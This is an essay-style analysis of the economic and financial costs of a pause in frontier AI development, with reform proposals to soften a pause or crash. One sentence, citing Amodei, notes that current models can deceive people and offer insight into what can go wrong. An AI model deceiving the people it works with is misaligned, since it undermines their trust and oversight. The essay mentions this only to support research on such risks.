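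Officials have similar fears. A draft US Treasury report warned of extensive economic risks if AI repeats the dot-com bubble, according to PYMNTS's *US Treasury Report Warns AI Bubble Could Trigger Economic Shockwaves* (2026). The BIS warned in June that a sharp fall in the value of AI companies could lead to a wider credit crunch, Fortune reported. Direct lending funds, a kind of private credit fund, had quadrupled their lending to AI and IT companies in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios.

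Only the additional damage from a pause counts against it. Suppose a financial crisis would cost $12 trillion and has a 30% chance of happening anyway. If a pause raised that chance to 50%, the extra expected cost would be $2.4 trillion (0.20 × $12 trillion), not the full $12 trillion.

The best reply is that a crash may not happen if development continues. If continued development would reduce the chance of a crisis to 5% and a pause would raise it to 50%, the pause would add $5.4 trillion to expected losses. The labs' revenue has also grown quickly, so loans that looked reckless in March may turn out to be sound if that growth continues for another two years.

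That reply works only for people who think the debt is basically sound. *Brace for Impact*, by the Open Markets Institute with Americans for Financial Reform, takes the opposite view and warns that the "odds of a deep and severe AI crash are rapidly increasing" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *New Analysis Finds Signs the AI Bubble Is About to Blow*). Someone who agrees can't blame a pause for most of the eventual losses.

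### Should a pause come sooner?

If AI debt keeps growing, someone who fears the financial damage of a pause but thinks one may eventually be necessary has a reason to want it early.

Defenders of waiting can answer that income may grow faster than debt. Suppose AI companies owe $2 trillion and earn $200 billion a year from AI. If their debt reached $4 trillion and their AI income reached $800 billion, they would owe twice as much but could repay it in half the time. Waiting also gives lenders time to sell long-term bonds in place of short loans, and regulators time to find out who is exposed. In 2026, however, debt was rising quickly and regulators still couldn't measure much of it.

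A pause can also come too early to be useful. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any serious way. He says studying them to learn about today's dangers was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The models of 2026, he writes, are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

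The best time to pause depends on the debt and on what researchers could learn during the pause. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two would now be very useful, the main scientific reason for delaying a pause no longer applies, but delaying it would still have a financial cost.

### Rewarding companies for growing

If a government refuses to pause an industry because it is too large, the industry has a reason to grow. The Open Markets Institute makes this objection to bailouts, from which companies learn that "if you can make yourself big enough, the government will come to your rescue". Protection from safety rules could have the same effect. A lab that expected such protection might sign longer contracts and borrow from more lenders than its business needed, because each commitment would make the lab harder to stop.

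Leicht compares OpenAI to the British East India Company, which Britain rescued in the 1770s with subsidies and protective laws because it didn't want to lose the company's trade and overseas administration. But he doubts that the American government would bail out AI companies today, partly because others could put their data centres and engineers to use.

Opponents of a pause can reply that refusing to reward the companies doesn't remove the cost. By the time a government has to decide, pension funds will already own the bonds, so a pause would hurt pensioners as well as executives. This is a strong argument about the immediate decision. It also implies that governments should limit risky borrowing now, much as they make banks hold more capital, so that they don't face the same decision with even more debt a few years later.

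### Who gains from the warning?

People who warn about the cost of a pause often have money or a reputation at stake in the boom. AI companies want permits, cheap power and favourable laws, and warning of economic collapse helps them argue for these. Investors who own AI shares lose money if people take the prospect of a pause seriously.

People calling for a slowdown may gain from it too. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, points out that a joint slowdown could ease the labs' finances, since they must pay for successive rounds of research while also buying computing for their customers, but adds that no public evidence shows this was the motive. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, is more suspicious and considers an expensive race for the most capable model a poor sales pitch. Allyn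 (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported that critics told NPR a slowdown could entrench the biggest labs just as others are trying to catch up.

None of this shows who is right. A banker who holds data-centre loans may know better than anyone how fragile they are. But when a forecast relies on figures its author won't publish, the author's financial interest is a good reason to give it less weight. The central banks' warnings deserve more weight, because central banks don't profit from AI shares and have published many of their numbers.

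### The case against a sudden stop

The case against a pause is strongest when the pause is sudden and only one country orders it. Governments would lose tax revenue just as more people needed help. On the earlier upper estimate, a harsh pause would cost the United States about $700 billion of output in a year. If the federal government collects 17 cents of each dollar of output, it would lose about $120 billion in revenue. It would also collect less tax on investment gains and pay more unemployment benefits. If investors then demanded an extra half a percentage point of interest on $10 trillion of government borrowing, the government would pay another $50 billion a year.

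The strategic harm is harder to estimate. If only American labs stopped, foreign labs could hire their engineers, win their customers and catch up with their models. Leicht thinks keeping US firms at the frontier clearly serves American and Western interests. A government that later changed its mind could not instantly restart construction or rehire a research team.

The Open Markets Institute rejects the claim that chatbots and similar systems are strategically important, arguing that they are too unreliable for military use. That position has become less convincing, because some of its evidence comes from Pentagon exercises in 2023 and 2024, and models have since become far more capable.

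A better reply to the strategic objection is to design a pause that also binds rivals, as Amodei's plan would. He thinks this could preserve America's lead, though it would take a good deal of trust and verification, especially if it included China. The objection is therefore much stronger against a pause by one country than against a joint pause that each side can verify.

### Ways to make a pause cheaper

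Some of the cost depends on decisions that governments and companies can make in advance.

**Advance notice** gives borrowers time to refinance and suppliers time to find new customers. For example, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month under a deal that takes 90 days' notice to end. If a pause began without warning, Anthropic might pay about $9.3 billion for capacity it no longer wanted. With three months' warning, it could give notice in time, and SpaceX could look for another customer. But a lab that knew the date might rush to finish its largest training run before the pause. To prevent this, a government could freeze the size of new runs the day it announces the pause and phase in the other limits later.

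**Gradual limits** give other users time to take up the computing power that the labs stop using. If the labs gave up a quarter of the world's AI computing power over two years, other uses could absorb it by growing about 15% a year, rather than by a third at once, ignoring new data centres. Gradual limits also provide less protection at first, so they suit a danger that is still distant better than one that has already arrived.

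Limits on capability could harm lenders less than limits on computing power. A cap on the size of data centres directly reduces demand for buildings and chips. If regulators instead stopped labs from training models beyond a tested level of ability, the labs could still use the same chips to serve customers or study safety.

Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can measure what a model might do. Mills notes that models reveal less about how they reach their answers and that thousands of agents are hard to audit as they work. Some people also distrust the evaluators because of their ties to the industry. Kokotajlo suggests a compromise in which labs would keep their computing power but not use it to improve models. Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were being used for.

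**Contracts** could include a clause that lets a lab defer part of its payments during a pause. Suppose a lab owes a supplier $10 billion a year for ten years, and a two-year pause begins after the second year. The clause lets the lab pay $6 billion in each year of the pause and spread the missing $8 billion over the last six years, which adds about $1.3 billion a year. If the supplier owes its own lenders $5 billion a year, it can still pay them in full. The supplier would want interest on the delayed money, and the clause wouldn't help if the lab went bankrupt. But lenders might accept a delay more readily than a right to cancel, because the lab would still owe the whole amount.

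**Disclosure** would help regulators find the weakest lenders before a panic. In June 2026 Senators Warren and Blumenthal introduced the *AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026), which would require the Office of Financial Research to collect data on AI financing and recommend ways to reduce the risk. AIMA's *U.S. Senate Introduces AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026) explains that the office would collect the data from financial companies such as banks, insurers and funds. The data would cover their holdings of debt and shares connected to AI hardware and infrastructure. Regulators would do better to collect it well before a crisis, because publishing every weak borrower's name during one could start the run they feared.

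Regulators could include a pause in bank stress tests. They might ask banks to assume that every frontier lab stops training for two years, used chips lose half their value, and no AI borrower can refinance for a year. They could then add a recession, heavy use of credit lines and withdrawals from private credit funds. The test would show which banks depend on the same few tenants, and would give regulators a reason to demand more capital from banks that failed it before a pause began.

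Emergency central bank lending could keep a panic from spreading into markets unrelated to AI. It would probably help most if it went to government bond markets and sound lenders, not to the owners of empty data centres. A central bank could lend against good assets at a fairly high interest rate, so that only those who needed the money would ask. Funds that expected this help might borrow more in the meantime, so it should come with limits on their borrowing.

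**Public guarantees** for AI debt are much harder to defend. OpenAI's finance chief had to retreat from the idea in 2025, but the demand for money remains. Ramzanali cites a J.P. Morgan analysis that subtracted what other sources could provide and labeled the remaining $1.4 trillion "Need for Alternative Capital/Government". A guarantee would protect lenders during a pause, but it would also encourage them to lend more and give the government a financial reason to keep the labs running. Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’* (2026) reports that campaigners want lawmakers to rule out bailouts in advance. Ramzanali also opposes bailouts, and says that any relief for companies should give the public something in return, such as shares.

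### What the 2020 closures showed

Governments have deliberately halted economic activity before. In March 2020, they closed restaurants, shops, theatres and offices in much of the world to slow the spread of COVID-19. US output fell by about 8% in the second quarter, and unemployment reached nearly 15% in April. American shares fell by about a third in five weeks.

A banking crisis did not follow, largely because governments and central banks acted on a huge scale. Congress approved about $2 trillion of aid that month. Its Paycheck Protection Program kept most small businesses afloat through the worst of the pandemic, provided they didn't lay off workers, according to the Open Markets Institute. The Federal Reserve bought government bonds and promised to support corporate borrowing. It could have bought up to $750 billion of corporate debt but bought only about $14 billion, because private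 lenders returned once they knew help was available. Share prices were back at a record high by August.

The closures show that a deliberate halt doesn't have to cause a financial crisis, even when it is sudden and affects far more of the economy than a pause in AI training would. They also suggest that a believable promise of support can calm lenders at little direct cost.

A pause would differ from the 2020 shutdowns in several ways, some of which make a pause look harder. In 2020, lenders could expect restaurants to fill up again when the virus receded. After a pause, AI companies might face strict rules for years, and their income might never fully recover. Inflation was also low in 2020, so the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates almost to zero, which would be much harder now. US inflation reached about 9% in 2022, and many economists blame the pandemic support for part of that.

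The politics of a pause would also differ from those of the pandemic. Most governments faced the same virus at the same time, and people could see hospitals filling up. The danger from AI is more disputed, and a country that pauses alone may worry about falling behind. The Open Markets Institute says that small businesses neither caused the pandemic nor could have foreseen it, whereas AI companies chose to take on their debts. Voters would probably be less willing to help a technology company than a local restaurant.

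A pause would leave most workplaces open and existing AI models running. A government could also spend months preparing for it, while officials had to invent much of their response to the 2020 pandemic within weeks.

### The Vanderbilt and Open Markets proposals

Ramzanali's paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator lists reforms for Congress to prepare before an AI crash. He thinks the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after 2008, suffered because lawmakers put it together quickly. Warren made a similar case at a Vanderbilt event in April and called for "simple structural reforms" to protect families, workers and small businesses (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event*, 2026).

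Ramzanali would ban chip and cloud companies from buying shares in their own customers if circular investments help cause a crash. He would also require public disclosure of all data-centre financing and stop states and cities from competing to subsidise construction. In Missouri, for example, a $25 million data centre that creates just 10 jobs can avoid all state and local sales taxes.

Other proposals address the aftermath of a crash. Government laboratories could buy failed data centres cheaply and turn them into a public cloud for researchers. Congress could expand unemployment insurance and create a digital version of the Works Progress Administration, which hired millions of people during the Great Depression. Ramzanali also wants a "Glass-Steagall for AI" that would separate the development of AI models from the ownership of data centres, as the 1933 law separated ordinary banking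 from investment banking.

The public cloud could be particularly useful during a pause, because it would give lenders another possible buyer for an empty site and researchers could use the chips to study the safety of existing models. But separating models from data centres might make a pause harder to survive. Google DeepMind can get through one partly because Alphabet has other income and other uses for the chips.

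The first Open Markets Institute report starts from a simpler principle, that failing companies should be allowed to fail. Scherer argues that an AI company can keep operating under bankruptcy protection while it renegotiates its debts, but that a large bank can't, because freezing its assets would lock up other people's money. For important financial firms, he suggests "speed bankruptcy", in which creditors immediately take over an insolvent firm from its shareholders. In the earlier example of a fund that had to sell its data-centre loans at 75 cents on the dollar, the fund's lenders could take it over and wait for the loans to be repaid. They wouldn't get their cash at once, but they could avoid the losses from a hurried sale.

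Scherer would also forbid technology giants from buying OpenAI, Anthropic or the neoclouds at fire-sale prices. This would protect competition but could increase lenders' losses, because the giants are the buyers best able to use thousands of second-hand chips. A regulator could let the giants rent or buy the chips while blocking takeovers of the companies.

Both authors would spend public money on people before companies. Scherer lists retirees, insurance policyholders and households whose utilities borrowed to build power plants for data centres. He is concerned about a bust, but the same households could also face higher bills if a pause left those plants without customers.
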